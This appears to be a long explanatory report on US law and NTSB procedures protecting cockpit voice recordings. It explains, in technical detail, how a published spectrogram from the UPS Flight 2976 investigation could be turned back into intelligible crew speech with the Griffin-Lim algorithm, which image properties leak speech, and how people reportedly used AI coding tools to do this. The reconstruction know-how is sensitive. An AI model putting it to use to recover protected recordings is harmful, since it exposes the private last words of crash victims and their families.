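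Judge Eduardo Robreno held that the ban exists to prevent disclosure of recordings made of the cockpit and that "the manner of recording is immaterial", according to the Justice Department's summary of the decision, *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB*. A handheld phone and a built-in camera would capture much the same scene. *Court opinions issued June 18, 2019* (Blutstein, 2019) reports that another opinion two months later again upheld the refusal to release the video.

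The Notice & Comment article argues that Robreno was wrong because "cockpit voice recorder" is a technical term for a particular device that must meet precise requirements. If Congress had wanted to protect every recording of a cockpit, it could have written "cockpit voice and video recordings" and left out the word "recorder". The article adds that phones hold much private material unrelated to the flight and that their owners, unlike the NTSB, should be free to share what they have lawfully recorded. The article's reading is more faithful to the wording, though Robreno's result fits the purpose of the law better. Their disagreement matters for other material that Congress did not name, because a judge who follows the law's purpose will apply the ban more broadly than one who follows its wording.

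The NTSB receives few requests for cockpit material, and it invoked Section 1114(c) five times in the year to September 2018. ProPublica's database of FOIA denials describes the exemption as covering any part of a recording and the parts of a transcript that the NTSB did not find relevant.

The NTSB may still be able to withhold a record that falls outside Section 1114(c). Its guidance also lists exemptions for the agency's internal analysis, for information from continuing investigations, and for personal information where privacy outweighs the public interest. If somebody requested an unpublished spectrogram, the NTSB might rely on one of these. In light of the Challenger litigation, it could argue that an image from which voices can be recovered contains personal information. But it would then have to justify secrecy on the facts of each case, which it doesn't have to do for recordings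 under Exemption 3.

### Recordings in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit over a crash, each side can normally use discovery to demand evidence from the other side and from third parties. Section 1154 of the U.S. Code exempts cockpit recordings from ordinary discovery, along with any part of a transcript and any still image that the NTSB has not published. A court can still give a party access under conditions that Congress first set in 1990: the judge must review the material privately, find that a fair trial requires its disclosure, issue a protective order, and seal anything used as evidence.

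Under this section, a party must start with the published transcript. To obtain the recording, it must show that this transcript, together with any further parts it has obtained through discovery, does not give it enough information for a fair trial. The NTSB's unpublished transcript is even harder to get, because a court can order its production only if the recording is unavailable. Although the NTSB publishes transcripts and never audio, this restriction makes sense in court, because a judge who has the recording can hear everything in it and does not need the unpublished transcript.

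*Ressler et al v. Boeing Company, Inc.* (Boland, 2012) applied these rules in a Colorado lawsuit. Boland, a federal magistrate judge, granted a motion to release a cockpit recording to the parties. The United States argued that the transcript was an insufficient substitute for the recording, according to the version published as *Ressler et al v. United States of America*. Everyone who received access had to sign a certificate promising to obey the protective order, and any court filing that contained even a portion of the recording had to follow the sealing rules.

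Section 1154 does not help people who only want to hear a recording. Wolk's firm tried to use it in the FOIA case, but Robreno agreed with the NTSB that it applies to litigation over crashes, not to FOIA suits. The section also bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, which helps explain why they may be eager to get the underlying recording.

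Like section 1114, section 1154 has no rule for an image made from sound. Congress defined "still image" in section 1154 as one obtained from a video recorder, and "transcript" as including written depictions of video. If a litigant asked for an unpublished spectrogram of a cockpit recording, a judge would first have to decide whether the fair-trial test applied. If the judge applied ordinary discovery rules instead, section 1154 would not require a protective order, even though the litigant might be able to use the image to hear the crew.

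## How investigators turn cockpit sound into transcripts and spectrograms

The NTSB makes transcripts and spectrograms in the same laboratory, but it has written far more rules for transcripts. Its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019), a guide for agency staff, covers in detail who may hear a recording and how a transcript reaches the public. The handbook's chapter on sound spectrum studies, the reports that use spectrograms to identify sounds, has four short paragraphs, none of which covers publishing the images.

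### Who may listen

Investigators secure the CVR at the crash site but may not open it or play it there. They try to cut its power by pulling a circuit breaker, because a recorder that keeps running will eventually record over the audio of the accident. Then they send it to Washington, sometimes on a commercial flight by arrangement with the captain. If the recorder was found in water, they ship it in water so that it doesn't dry out.

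At the laboratory, a CVR specialist copies the whole recording without filtering or altering it. The specialist then plays it to the directors of the NTSB's Office of Research and Engineering and its Office of Aviation Safety, or to their deputies. If they hear something urgent, they telephone the investigator in charge at the crash site, but they may never play the recording over the phone or email its contents. The directors decide how much of the recording to document, and whether it needs a transcript or only a summary.

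Only the specialist, the two directors and the investigator in charge may listen to the recording without special permission. Sumwalt, the former chairman, wrote in his Informa Markets article that he could not enter the recorder laboratory without an escort, even though he had a top-secret clearance.

If the directors want a transcript, the NTSB usually convenes a CVR group, made up of an NTSB chairman and specialists from the parties. It must invite the Federal Aviation Administration, and it usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, with one representative each. At least one member must be a pilot qualified on the aircraft model, and the group typically includes people who know the crew's voices. The group may not include pilots who survived the accident, anyone who holds a legal position with a party, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

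Before listening, members sign a log and a nondisclosure agreement, promising not to disclose anything from the recording or transcript unless the NTSB expressly authorises it. Anyone who breaks the promise faces immediate dismissal from the investigation and possibly "further legal sanction". With the NTSB's approval, members may tell their employers about something that bears directly on safety, so that an airline can fix a dangerous fault without waiting for the transcript, but they may never pass on the crew's remarks or conversations.

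Members can listen only as a group. According to Sumwalt, they take any notes on blue paper supplied by the NTSB, and staff count the sheets and destroy them at the end of each day. He says phones stay in lockers outside the room. The handbook is a little looser, since it lets members use mobile devices to consult manuals and charts, but not to call or text. The practice Sumwalt describes is safer, because members could use a phone in the room to record the audio.

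Sumwalt concluded that any leak of a recording must have come from someone who signed the log. That was reasonable when people could hear a recording only by sitting in the room or obtaining a copy. But the log could not identify the people who reconstructed the UPS audio in May 2026, because they had never been in the laboratory.

### Agreeing on the words

The group first listens to the entire recording without pausing. The chairman then replays it phrase by phrase, sometimes word by word, and types what the members hear so that it appears on screens in front of them. They try to agree on each passage before moving on, and the work usually takes more than a day. If they cannot agree, the directors may let the transcript show both versions.

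The group also rates the recording's sound quality on the NTSB's five-grade scale, which runs from excellent to unusable. A "good" rating means most of the crew's conversation is easy to understand, though several words or phrases may be lost. If Inman was using this scale when he described the UPS recording as good quality, the group had fairly clear speech to work with.

Members may write down only what they hear, without interpreting it. They describe sounds other than speech as a "sound similar to" a source such as a windshield wiper motor or a moving seat. The NTSB warns them to be careful with clicks and thumps. A noise must be distinctive enough to recognise without its context. Otherwise, a member who knows that the pilots were about to lower the landing gear might mistake any clunk for the gear handle.

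This caution makes the transcript more reliable, but it also leaves puzzling sounds unidentified, even when their sources could matter to the investigation. The NTSB then needs a way to identify the sounds other than listening again.

### Clearing the transcript for release

Under the handbook, the group transcribes all the conversation in its assigned part of the recording and does not decide what is relevant. The two directors read the draft and may cut irrelevant remarks and expletives, marking each cut. Sumwalt describes a different practice, in which the group often skips talk that seems unrelated to the accident and enters "non-pertinent conversation". The written procedure is better because an airline and a pilots' union may both want an embarrassing exchange left out, and their representatives should not decide whether it matters.

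The transcript also replaces people's names with @ and expletives with #. Sumwalt found a reference to himself in the transcript of USAir Flight 405, which crashed at New York's LaGuardia Airport in 1992. Minutes before the crash, the first officer had mentioned an article by "Robert @". Sumwalt also recalls more than 110 deleted expletives in 26 minutes of recording from a Learjet 35A that crashed at Teterboro.

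When the text is final, staff destroy the notes and earlier drafts. This protects the crew's privacy but makes it hard to check what the directors cut. If someone suspected another omission like the one in the Delta 1141 transcript, only the recording would show what was missing.

Surviving crew members may listen to the recording and read the transcript as a courtesy. The NTSB can note their comments in the accompanying factual report, but it will not change the transcript. Other NTSB staff who need a copy must sign for it and return it for destruction, and nobody may send one electronically. The parties, whose specialists helped write the transcript, must wait for its public release. Until then, the docket contains a placeholder, which the recorder specialist replaces with the CVR report just before release.

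### What a sound spectrum study can find

A CVR group can identify a sound only if somebody recognises it. In a sound spectrum study, an engineer measures the sound's frequency and strength. According to the handbook, such a study can reveal engine speed, noise from meshing gears and the aircraft's speed over the ground "under ideal conditions".

Engine speed is the simplest example. A fan with 30 blades that turns 100 times a second produces 3,000 pulses of air a second, which make a tone at 3,000 hertz (Hz), or 3 kilohertz (kHz). If the tone falls to 2.4 kHz, the fan has slowed by a fifth. A listener might notice the drop in pitch but could not work out the engine speed by ear, particularly with people talking over it.

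Investigators relied on this method after a Learjet 60 ran off the end of a runway in Columbia, South Carolina, on 19 September 2008 (NTSB, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, 2010). A tyre had failed during the takeoff run, and the pilots had tried to stop. The aircraft had no flight data recorder, so investigators had no direct record of what its engines had done. The procedure for stopping was to reduce the engines to idle, deploy the thrust reversers, which direct thrust forward to slow the aircraft, and then increase power again. In a 2009 safety recommendation letter, the NTSB reported that the engine sound showed power falling and then rising to about 80 per cent of maximum, which was consistent with a pilot following the procedure. The NTSB also raised concerns in the letter about the design of the reverser system.

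Investigators used the same recording to calculate the Learjet's speed and initial acceleration. Its tyres made a noise each time they crossed a groove cut into the runway, and the investigators measured the time between these noises. If grooves are 1.5 inches apart, for example, and a tyre crosses 1,000 of them a second, the aircraft is travelling at 125 feet a second, or about 74 knots.

Investigators can detect a vibration too slow for the recorder to capture directly. *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (Cash, 2002) describes an attempt to do this for American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300 that lost its vertical tail and crashed in Belle Harbor, New York, in November 2001. The investigators wanted to know whether the airframe had vibrated abnormally. A large airliner naturally vibrates at about 5 to 15 Hz, but Flight 587's tape recorder was designed for sounds from 200 Hz to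 just over 5,000 Hz.

Cash, an NTSB engineer, and his group therefore examined the hiss of air rushing past the aircraft. A vibrating airframe makes this hiss grow louder and softer at the same rate as the vibration. The group measured these changes at frequencies above about 2,000 Hz, to keep voices and other cockpit sounds from distorting the result, and found a fairly steady vibration of 6 to 12 Hz. They also removed everything above 100 Hz and made spectrograms of the rest, but loud cockpit noises made this second technique useless for the last part of the recording. Neither technique showed any unusual vibration before the first sign of trouble on the transcript.

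### The click on Atlas Air Flight 3591

A brief sound is much harder to identify than the steady tone of an engine. On 23 February 2019, Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon, dived into Trinity Bay near Houston, killing all three people on board. Thirty-two seconds earlier, the CVR had recorded a click as the aircraft switched into go-around mode, which adds power and begins a climb when pilots abandon a landing. The aircraft was still about 40 miles from the airport, and nobody on board had mentioned going around.

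Pressing and releasing a 767's go-around switch makes a double click. Investigators filtered the poor-quality recording and compared its single click with the sound of a switch. Air Cargo News' *Atlas 767 crash* reported that they thought it might be the second of the two clicks, made when the switch was released, but the audio was too degraded for them to be sure. In its final report, the NTSB called the sounds similar but said the study could not conclusively determine the source. Sumwalt later wrote that investigators had "confirmed" the click was consistent with the switch, which overstates a tentative result.

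The flight data recorder had already logged the change of mode, so the investigation did not depend on the click. The NTSB concluded that the first officer's wrist or watch had probably hit the switch in turbulence, and that he responded to the unexpected climb by pushing the aircraft into a dive. The sound study was more useful for timing the alarms. It showed that a warning siren probably started at 12:38:56 and continued for at least three seconds, but it did not show whether the siren lasted until the end of the recording.

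### Publishing the studies

The NTSB was publishing sound spectrum studies long before the UPS crash. The Flight 587 study was a public exhibit and included spectrograms made from cockpit microphone audio. When the agency opened the Atlas Air docket, its announcement listed the sound spectrum study and the transcript among more than 3,000 pages of material.

The written procedures came later. The November 2001 edition of the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* had no chapter on these studies. The 2019 edition has one, under which the investigator in charge decides whether to order a study, in consultation with the head of the recorder division. A specialist often does the work alone, though the NTSB can form a group if it needs outside expertise. If the parties decline to take part, the agency will still "issue a report". The chapter contains no instruction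 to check whether an image shows speech and no separate step for approving the image's release.

The handbook reminds staff that the disclosure law binds anyone who learns what is on a recording. NTSB spokesman Peter Knudson told NPR that the agency had "longstanding procedures in place" to protect cockpit recordings. The handbook supports that statement for the audio and the transcript, but for spectrograms it gave staff only a general duty of secrecy, with no practical guidance on how an image might breach it.

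The omission did little harm in the Flight 587 study because its spectrograms showed only sounds below 100 Hz, and almost everything that makes speech intelligible lies above that. The UPS investigators were looking for sound at much higher frequencies.

### The ringing on UPS Flight 2976

The NTSB found that the ringing on the UPS recording began at 17:13:05.5 local time, shortly after the pilots raised the nose for takeoff, and continued at varying strength until the recording ended. Its main frequency was about 6.35 kHz, well above the highest note on a piano. A second tone, at about 2.1 kHz, accompanied it. Investigators could not identify either sound.

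The flight data ended at about 17:13:30, so the ringing lasted roughly 25 seconds. The repeating bell that Inman had described to reporters was a separate sound that lasted about as long. Investigators used a spectrogram to isolate and measure the faint ringing, which was recorded while an alarm sounded and the crew dealt with an emergency.

Measuring a tone does not reveal its source, however. To identify it, investigators needed a matching sound from a known source, as they had with the Atlas Air switch. Three days after the crash, AVweb reported that UPS would provide an MD-11 of the same configuration for comparison. Investigators later recorded sounds on another of the airline's MD-11s. By 30 May 2026, after the hearing, they had still not identified the ringing, possibly because it came from something damaged in the accident, which an intact aircraft would not reproduce.

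The higher tone's frequency is almost exactly three times that of the lower one. A vibrating object often produces tones at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency, so the two tones may have had a single source. The ratio could also be a coincidence, and even if it isn't, it doesn't identify the source.

Identifying the ringing may not explain the crash. It began at about the time the engine came off, so it could be a consequence of the failure, and the cracked fittings are much stronger evidence of the cause. It was still sensible to investigate, because a sound from a damaged system or an unfamiliar warning could help show what the crew faced in those 25 seconds.

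The search covered the same frequencies as the pilots' voices. A traditional telephone line carries sound from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which is enough to understand speech and usually to recognise the speaker. The lower of the two tones falls inside that range. An image that showed both tones and the sound around them would also show much of what the crew said and how they said it.

### From two hours to 25

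The UPS recorder held about two hours of audio, which is typical of the digital recorders now in service. Older recorders kept only 30 minutes. Two hours is plenty when a crash stops the recorder, but after a less serious incident the aircraft may stay powered long enough for the recorder to overwrite the evidence. In January 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule requiring recorders on newly built aircraft to keep 25 hours. The rule does not by itself require new recorders on older aircraft such as the UPS MD-11.

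The longer recordings should save evidence that investigators now lose, but they will also contain the conversations of many more people. The flight data recorder on the UPS aircraft held about 63 hours of data from 24 flights, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. At that rate, 25 hours of cockpit audio would have covered nine or ten flights, or somewhat fewer if the recorder had also been running on the ground. Most of the pilots on those flights might have had nothing to do with the accident. The directors could leave the earlier flights out of the transcript, but the NTSB would still have to keep their audio secret.

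## How a spectrogram is turned back into sound

Recovering sound from a spectrogram requires undoing the fixed series of steps a computer used to make it. Most of these steps are easy to undo approximately, but it is hard to undo the one that discards phase, the position of each wave in its cycle.

### From sound to picture

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, because a wave needs at least two samples per cycle.

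The program first cuts the list into short slices. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 30 milliseconds as the typical length. Speech changes little in that time, so one slice usually contains part of a single vowel or hiss. Longer slices separate neighbouring frequencies better, while shorter ones show more exactly when a sound occurred.

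An abrupt cut creates false frequencies. To reduce them, the program multiplies each slice by a window, a curve that rises from about zero to a peak in the middle and falls back again. This almost silences the edges of each slice. To avoid losing that sound, the program overlaps the slices, so that sound at the edge of one falls near the middle of another. The overlap also makes a spectrogram reversible.

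Next comes the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which measures the frequencies in each slice:

X(m, k) = Σ x(mH + n) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

In this formula, x is the list of samples, w is the window and N is the number of samples in a slice. H is the hop, the number of samples between the starts of consecutive slices. The number m identifies the slice and k the frequency. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete k cycles within the slice. The program multiplies the slice by each wave separately and adds up the results, which gives a number a for the match with the cosine and a number b for the match with the sine.

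The magnitude, or strength, of the frequency is √(a² + b²). The relative sizes and signs of a and b give the phase. A spectrogram shows only the magnitude, usually in decibels (dB). Each tenfold drop in magnitude lowers the level by 20 dB, so if the loudest magnitude is set at 0 dB, one ten-thousandth of it is at −80 dB. This scale keeps faint sounds visible beside loud ones.

Finally, the program turns decibels into colours. It might divide the range into 256 levels and look up a colour for each. *AudioVMAF* (2023), a tool that predicts audio quality from spectrograms, does this with a range of 70 dB. The choice of colours is arbitrary. The audio editor Audacity runs from black for the quietest sounds through purple and orange to white, while a popular Python plotting library runs from blue to yellow. As long as each level has its own colour, anyone with the colour bar that often accompanies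 a spectrogram can turn the pixels back into decibels.

### What the picture leaves out

The greatest loss is phase, which holds the fine timing of the sound within each slice. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Signal Estimation from Short-time Spectral Magnitude*, Nawab (1982) pointed out that a signal and the same signal reversed in time have identical magnitudes. One column of a spectrogram therefore cannot show whether a click came early or late in its slice, or whether a sound was growing or fading.

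Quiet detail also disappears, because everything below the bottom of the colour scale gets the same colour. Everything above the top also gets a single colour. If the scale covers only 40 dB and a loud alarm sets the top, any part of a voice with less than a hundredth of the alarm's amplitude is lost.

Saving and publishing the picture can lose more detail. Shrinking it merges neighbouring values. JPEG discards fine variation within small blocks of pixels and usually stores colour less sharply than brightness, which is a problem when colour represents loudness. PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. Labels, arrows and gridlines hide the data under them. A vertical line covers every frequency for a few hundredths of a second, while a horizontal line covers one narrow band of frequencies across the whole picture. Anyone reconstructing the sound has to fill these gaps from the pixels on each side.

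A large, clean image can keep all these other losses small, but even a perfect one has no phase.

### Why the loss of phase is not fatal

A single magnitude does not determine both a and b, because infinitely many pairs give the same magnitude. But a spectrogram contains many related magnitudes. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a page from an online speech-processing textbook, explains that overlapping slices contain some of the same sound, and that windowing spreads each frequency into its neighbours. Phases that suit one slice may therefore be impossible for the next.

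*STFT Phase Retrieval* (Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi, 2015) gives an example of what goes wrong when slices don't overlap. The sound has three samples, 1, 2 and 3. One slice contains 1, and another contains 2 and 3. Changing the sound to 1, −2, −3 leaves every magnitude the same, because reversing the sign of a whole slice doesn't affect its magnitudes. Adding an overlapping slice that contains the first two samples rules out the altered sound. At zero frequency the STFT is the sum of the samples in the slice, so the magnitude is 3 for the original sound and 1 for the altered one.

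Nawab, Quatieri and Lim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in *Signal reconstruction from short-time Fourier transform magnitude* (1983) that, under mild restrictions, the magnitudes of a signal's short-time Fourier transform determine the signal uniquely. Nawab's thesis proves this for slices that advance one sample at a time, and its method works on paper for a very short sound.

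Suppose the unknown samples are 2, 3 and −1, and each slice holds two samples, with a flat window. The first slice contains only the first sample. Its magnitude is 2, so the sample is 2 or −2. We choose 2. The next slice contains 2 and an unknown sample, x. At zero frequency, its magnitude is |2 + x| = 5, so x is 3 or −7. At the highest frequency, the STFT subtracts one sample from the other, and the magnitude is |2 − x| = 1, so x is 3 or 1. Only 3 fits both. The third slice contains 3 and another unknown sample, y. Its magnitudes are |3 + y| = 2 and |3 − y| = 4, so y must be −1.

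Choosing −2 at the start would have produced −2, −3 and 1, which is the same waveform upside down. The loudspeaker cone would move in where it would otherwise have moved out, and a listener would hear no difference. Mathematicians therefore say that the magnitudes determine a signal "up to its sign".

The proof requires the person doing the calculation to know the window, which must contain no zeros. The sound must have a definite beginning or end, and it must not contain a silent gap about as long as a slice, because flipping the sign of everything after such a gap would not change any magnitude. Real recordings seldom have gaps of perfect digital silence, and a recording from a cockpit with the engines running is especially unlikely to have one.

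The problem is harder when slices advance by several samples at a time. For this case, Nawab's proof of uniqueness required that the hop be at most half a slice and that the first hop's worth of samples already be known. He showed that without those samples, some signals have the same magnitudes as others that differ by more than a sign. Jaganathan and colleagues later proved that such signals are exceptional. If neighbouring slices overlap at all and the STFT measures at least twice as many frequencies as there are samples in a slice, the magnitudes determine almost every signal that has no zero samples.

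These theorems require exact magnitudes, but an image supplies rounded ones. Rounding makes it risky to calculate samples one after another, because each sample depends on the ones before it and an early error spreads. Nawab developed versions that used more of the available magnitudes and were less sensitive to rounding. The method that became standard adjusts the whole sound at once.

### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

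Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim, who was also one of the authors of the 1983 uniqueness result, published their algorithm in 1984. It starts with the magnitudes from the image and searches for phases that fit them:

1. Give every magnitude a random phase.
2. Turn each slice back into samples with the inverse Fourier transform, and average the overlapping slices into one continuous sound.
3. Compute the STFT of that sound, which gives new phases and new magnitudes.
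4. Keep the new phases, but replace the new magnitudes with the ones from the image.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat until the sound stops improving.

At first the slices don't match where they overlap, because their phases are random. Step 2 averages them into one sound, weighting the middle of each slice more heavily than its edges, in proportion to the window. Step 3 computes new phases from that sound, so they are more consistent than the random ones, and step 4 makes the magnitudes match the picture again. *GLA-Grad++* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, describes the procedure as alternating between two requirements, that the magnitudes match the picture and that the slices fit together as one sound.

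The algorithm reduces this error:

E = Σ (|X(m, k)| − S(m, k))², summed over every slice m and frequency k

S is the magnitude from the image, and X is the STFT of the current sound. An error of zero means that the sound would produce exactly the same picture. The error does not directly measure how far the sound is from the original, which the person running the program does not have.

Griffin and Lim showed that E never rises from one round to the next, but it can stop falling while still far above its lowest possible value. Aalto's textbook page gives an example with two artificial tones, each 400 samples long, in slices of 100 samples. The algorithm recovers the higher tone, which completes about 35 cycles, fairly well. The lower tone completes fewer than three cycles, so no slice contains a full one, and the algorithm gets stuck on a wrong answer.

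Sun and Smith (2012), in *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They made 20 random signals of 32 samples each, ran the algorithm from ten random starting points per signal and kept the best result. With slices of 21 samples, the algorithm found a nearly exact match for all 20 signals when each slice started one sample after the previous one, for 13 when it started five samples after, and for none when it started ten samples after.

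Sun and Smith's own method, which reformulates the problem to avoid false minima, solved all 20 at a hop of five but only four at a hop of ten, so overlap evidently matters with any algorithm. The method must also estimate a square table with as many rows as the sound has samples, which is more than 100,000 for three seconds of CD-quality audio. When Sun and Smith added noise to the magnitudes, the method's advantage over Griffin-Lim became much less clear.

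Those experiments were a harsher test than is needed here, because the signals were tiny and random and success meant matching the magnitudes almost perfectly. A listener can understand speech that is well short of perfect. Aalto University also ran 32 rounds on a real speech sample and judged the overall quality good, but the distortion was fairly easy to hear. Typical faults are extra reverberation and "phasiness", a smeared, hollow quality. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) attributes both to poor starting phases.

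If the magnitudes are accurate, the reconstructed sound can be very close to the original. Elliott and Theunissen (2009), in *The Modulation Transfer Function for Speech Intelligibility*, made spectrograms of 100 spoken sentences and used an iterative method of this kind to turn them back into sound. After 20 iterations, the remaining error averaged 2.5 per cent, and they reported that the sentences sounded very similar to the originals.

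Researchers have since improved the 1984 procedure while keeping its principle. *Beyond Griffin-Lim* (Peer, Welker and Gerkmann, 2022) combined it with a method from optics and got better speech in fewer rounds. *Faster than Fast* (Nenov, Nguyen and Balazs, 2023) described an accelerated version that can also end with a significantly smaller error.

Rounding, compression and labels also alter the values in a published image. *Sparse Pursuit and Dictionary Learning for Blind Source Separation* (2018) notes that not every picture is the spectrogram of some sound. A damaged one usually isn't, so no sound has a spectrogram that matches it exactly. Griffin-Lim then looks for a sound whose spectrogram comes close, which partly compensates for the damage. But *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) states that some artificial sets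 of magnitudes never produce good audio, however long the algorithm runs.

### A worked example

A 30-second recording of one person talking, at 16,000 samples a second, has 480,000 samples. A program might cut it into slices of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, and start a new slice every 256 samples, or 16 milliseconds. Almost every sample therefore falls in four slices. If the program adds a little silence at the ends so that the slices fit exactly, the spectrogram has 1,875 columns, one for each slice.

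Each column has 513 values, for frequencies from zero to 8,000 Hz in steps of about 16 Hz. In total, there are 961,875 magnitudes, twice as many as the recording had samples. Because of the overlap, the STFT originally had about four times as many numbers as necessary, with two at nearly every point, and the spectrogram keeps only one of the two.

A surplus of numbers does not prove that only one sound fits them. The theorems of Nawab and of Jaganathan and colleagues do not strictly cover this example, because a standard STFT of 1,024 samples measures only half as many frequencies as the theorems require. But Jaganathan and colleagues observe that, in practice, Griffin-Lim tends to find the best solution when slices overlap substantially, and the slices here overlap by three-quarters.

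The program then colours the picture, using 256 levels to cover 80 dB, so each step is about 0.3 dB. A magnitude one hundredth of the loudest is at −40 dB, exactly halfway up the scale. This falls between levels 127 and 128, and the program rounds it to 128. Reading the colour back gives −39.84 dB, so the recovered magnitude is 1.8 per cent too high. No value within the range can have a larger rounding error, and speech easily remains intelligible with an error this small.

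At one byte per level, the picture takes up about 962,000 bytes before compression, while the recording takes up 960,000 at the usual two bytes per sample. A full-resolution spectrogram can therefore hold as much data as the sound it came from. Claburn reported that Manley, in his warning about the UPS image, referred to "the megabytes of data encoded in this image". File size is only a rough guide, but publishers should be concerned when an image holds megabytes of data for half a minute of sound.

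If someone shrinks the spectrogram to 600 pixels wide to fit a page, each column of pixels covers 50 milliseconds and merges about three of the original columns. Even with all 513 rows intact, only 307,800 values remain for 480,000 samples. In general, no algorithm can determine the exact waveform from those values. Running Griffin-Lim would first require stretching the image back to about 1,875 columns and filling in the missing ones with estimates. Programs trained on recorded speech also have to guess, though their guesses are more likely to be right.

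To understand speech, however, listeners need only the changes in loudness at different frequencies, not the exact waveform, and 20 columns a second can show changes that repeat up to ten times a second. Elliott and Theunissen tested which changes matter by removing some of them from spoken sentences and playing the results to volunteers against background noise. Comprehension fell significantly when they removed changes that repeated more than about 12 times a second, and fell again when they lowered the limit to about six. Changes that repeated between one and seven times a second mattered most.

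Columns of 50 milliseconds preserve syllables, which come at about two to five a second. They also preserve the rhythm of a sentence, long vowels, the hiss of an "s" and the slow rise and fall of the voice. Individual speech sounds come faster, at roughly 15 to 30 a second, and these blur. The burst of a "t" or "k" may last only about a hundredth of a second, and both it and the short silence before it may be lost. A listener would probably follow much of the speech but confuse words that differ by one quick consonant.

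The table shows the same recording at three widths, with all 513 rows kept each time.

| Width | Time per column | Fastest visible change | Values | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,875 pixels | 16 ms | 31 cycles a second | 961,875 | Nearly all the speech, including most consonants |
| 600 pixels | 50 ms | 10 cycles a second | 307,800 | Syllables, vowels and intonation, with blurred consonants |
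| 150 pixels | 200 ms | 2.5 cycles a second | 76,950 | Pauses and slow changes in loudness and pitch, but few words |

### Which images give speech away

The first requirement for recovering intelligible speech from a spectrogram is a wide enough frequency range. An image that stops at 100 Hz, as the Flight 587 spectrograms did, is inadequate however detailed it is. One that covers the telephone range, up to 3,400 Hz, includes enough frequencies for intelligible speech, and one that reaches 8,000 Hz includes more than enough.

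Within that range, the height of the image in pixels affects the words and the voice differently. Vowels depend on formants, broad bands of strong frequencies that change with the shape of the mouth and throat, and even a fairly coarse image shows them. The pitch of a voice appears as much finer horizontal stripes, about 150 Hz apart for a typical man and more than 200 Hz apart for a typical woman. Showing these stripes takes at least two rows of pixels per stripe, so an image whose rows each cover more than about 75 Hz will lose the pitch of many male voices.

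Elliott and Theunissen removed changes faster than 7.75 cycles a second from spoken sentences, along with all but the coarser patterns across frequency. Listeners still recognised 75 per cent of the words, compared with about 90 per cent when nothing was removed. In principle, an image of 465 by 60 pixels could hold that much detail for the 30-second example. That is about 28,000 values, or three per cent of the full spectrogram. A real image would need more pixels, since nobody can recover the values between them perfectly, and a cockpit may be noisier than the laboratory was.

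The reduction degraded the voices more than the words. Listeners to the reduced sentences identified the speaker's sex correctly only 77 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and most of their errors were mistaking women for men. A coarse spectrogram could therefore reveal many of the words while hiding some of what makes a voice personal, whereas a detailed one reveals both. The NTSB may have published those words in the transcript anyway.

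Fine pixels don't help if the original time slices were too long or too short. Slices of 200 milliseconds smear syllables together, and slices of five milliseconds merge the stripes that show pitch. Enlarging the picture afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail. The colour scale also has to reach from the loudest sound down to the speech. Decibels help because a 256-level scale that shows magnitudes directly gives the same colour to everything below about one five-hundredth of the loudest value.

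A person can reconstruct the sound without knowing the NTSB's exact settings. The printed axes give the scales for time and frequency, and the colour bar gives the scale for loudness. The slice length and window may be missing, but the person can easily try several common choices and keep the one that leaves the smallest error.

A PDF can store an image at a far higher resolution than the page displays. A spectrogram that looks like a small, blurry strip on the screen may have thousands of columns, and free software can extract all of them. Someone who checks the document by eye before publishing it could badly underestimate how much sound can be recovered from it.

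## What AI contributed and how faithful the reconstructed audio was

People who converted the UPS image in May 2026 did not need to understand this mathematics. John McElhone runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, and he often uses AI tools to write code. He told NPR, in a story published by Michigan Public, that he knew nothing about audio but had turned the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He did not post the result. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots killed* relays a similar account from Ars Technica, in which an X user said the job took ten minutes with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both accounts may come from the same person, since NPR did not name McElhone's tool and Engadget did not name the user.

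McElhone gave the AI little credit. "The AI is just using tools that already exist," he said, adding that somebody could write the code by hand, though it would take much longer. By his account, the AI wrote a program that made the sound rather than making the sound itself, a distinction that much of the coverage missed.

### A coding tool, a trained model or a synthetic voice

A coding tool writes a program from a request in plain English. To reverse a spectrogram, the program has to extract the image from the PDF, match its colours to loudness levels and pass the resulting magnitudes to a method such as Griffin-Lim. The AI's choice of settings can affect the sound, but the AI does not supply any speech. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a paper on robots that communicate by sound, notes that Griffin-Lim has "zero learned parameters", meaning that nothing in it comes from training on examples.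 The algorithm contains no information about human speech, so it cannot fill a gap with a likely word.

A learned model contains information about what speech usually sounds like, which it gets from training on many hours of recorded speech. It uses this information to fill in detail missing from a damaged spectrogram, so part of what a listener hears may come from other people's voices.

Text-to-speech software can read the published transcript aloud in a synthetic voice without using a spectrogram. With samples of a pilot's voice, it may even imitate that pilot, but the result is still a guess at how the pilot spoke in those seconds.

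In the UPS case, the evidence suggests that people reconstructed the audio with coding tools and an old algorithm. Both ten-minute accounts fit that explanation. The clip that Skores described for CNN included sounds from the NTSB's tests on another aircraft, which a voice reading the transcript would not have produced. It also had background noise and echoes, which learned clean-up tools are designed to remove, so probably nobody used one on that clip. However, people posted more than one clip, and somebody could have used such a tool on another.

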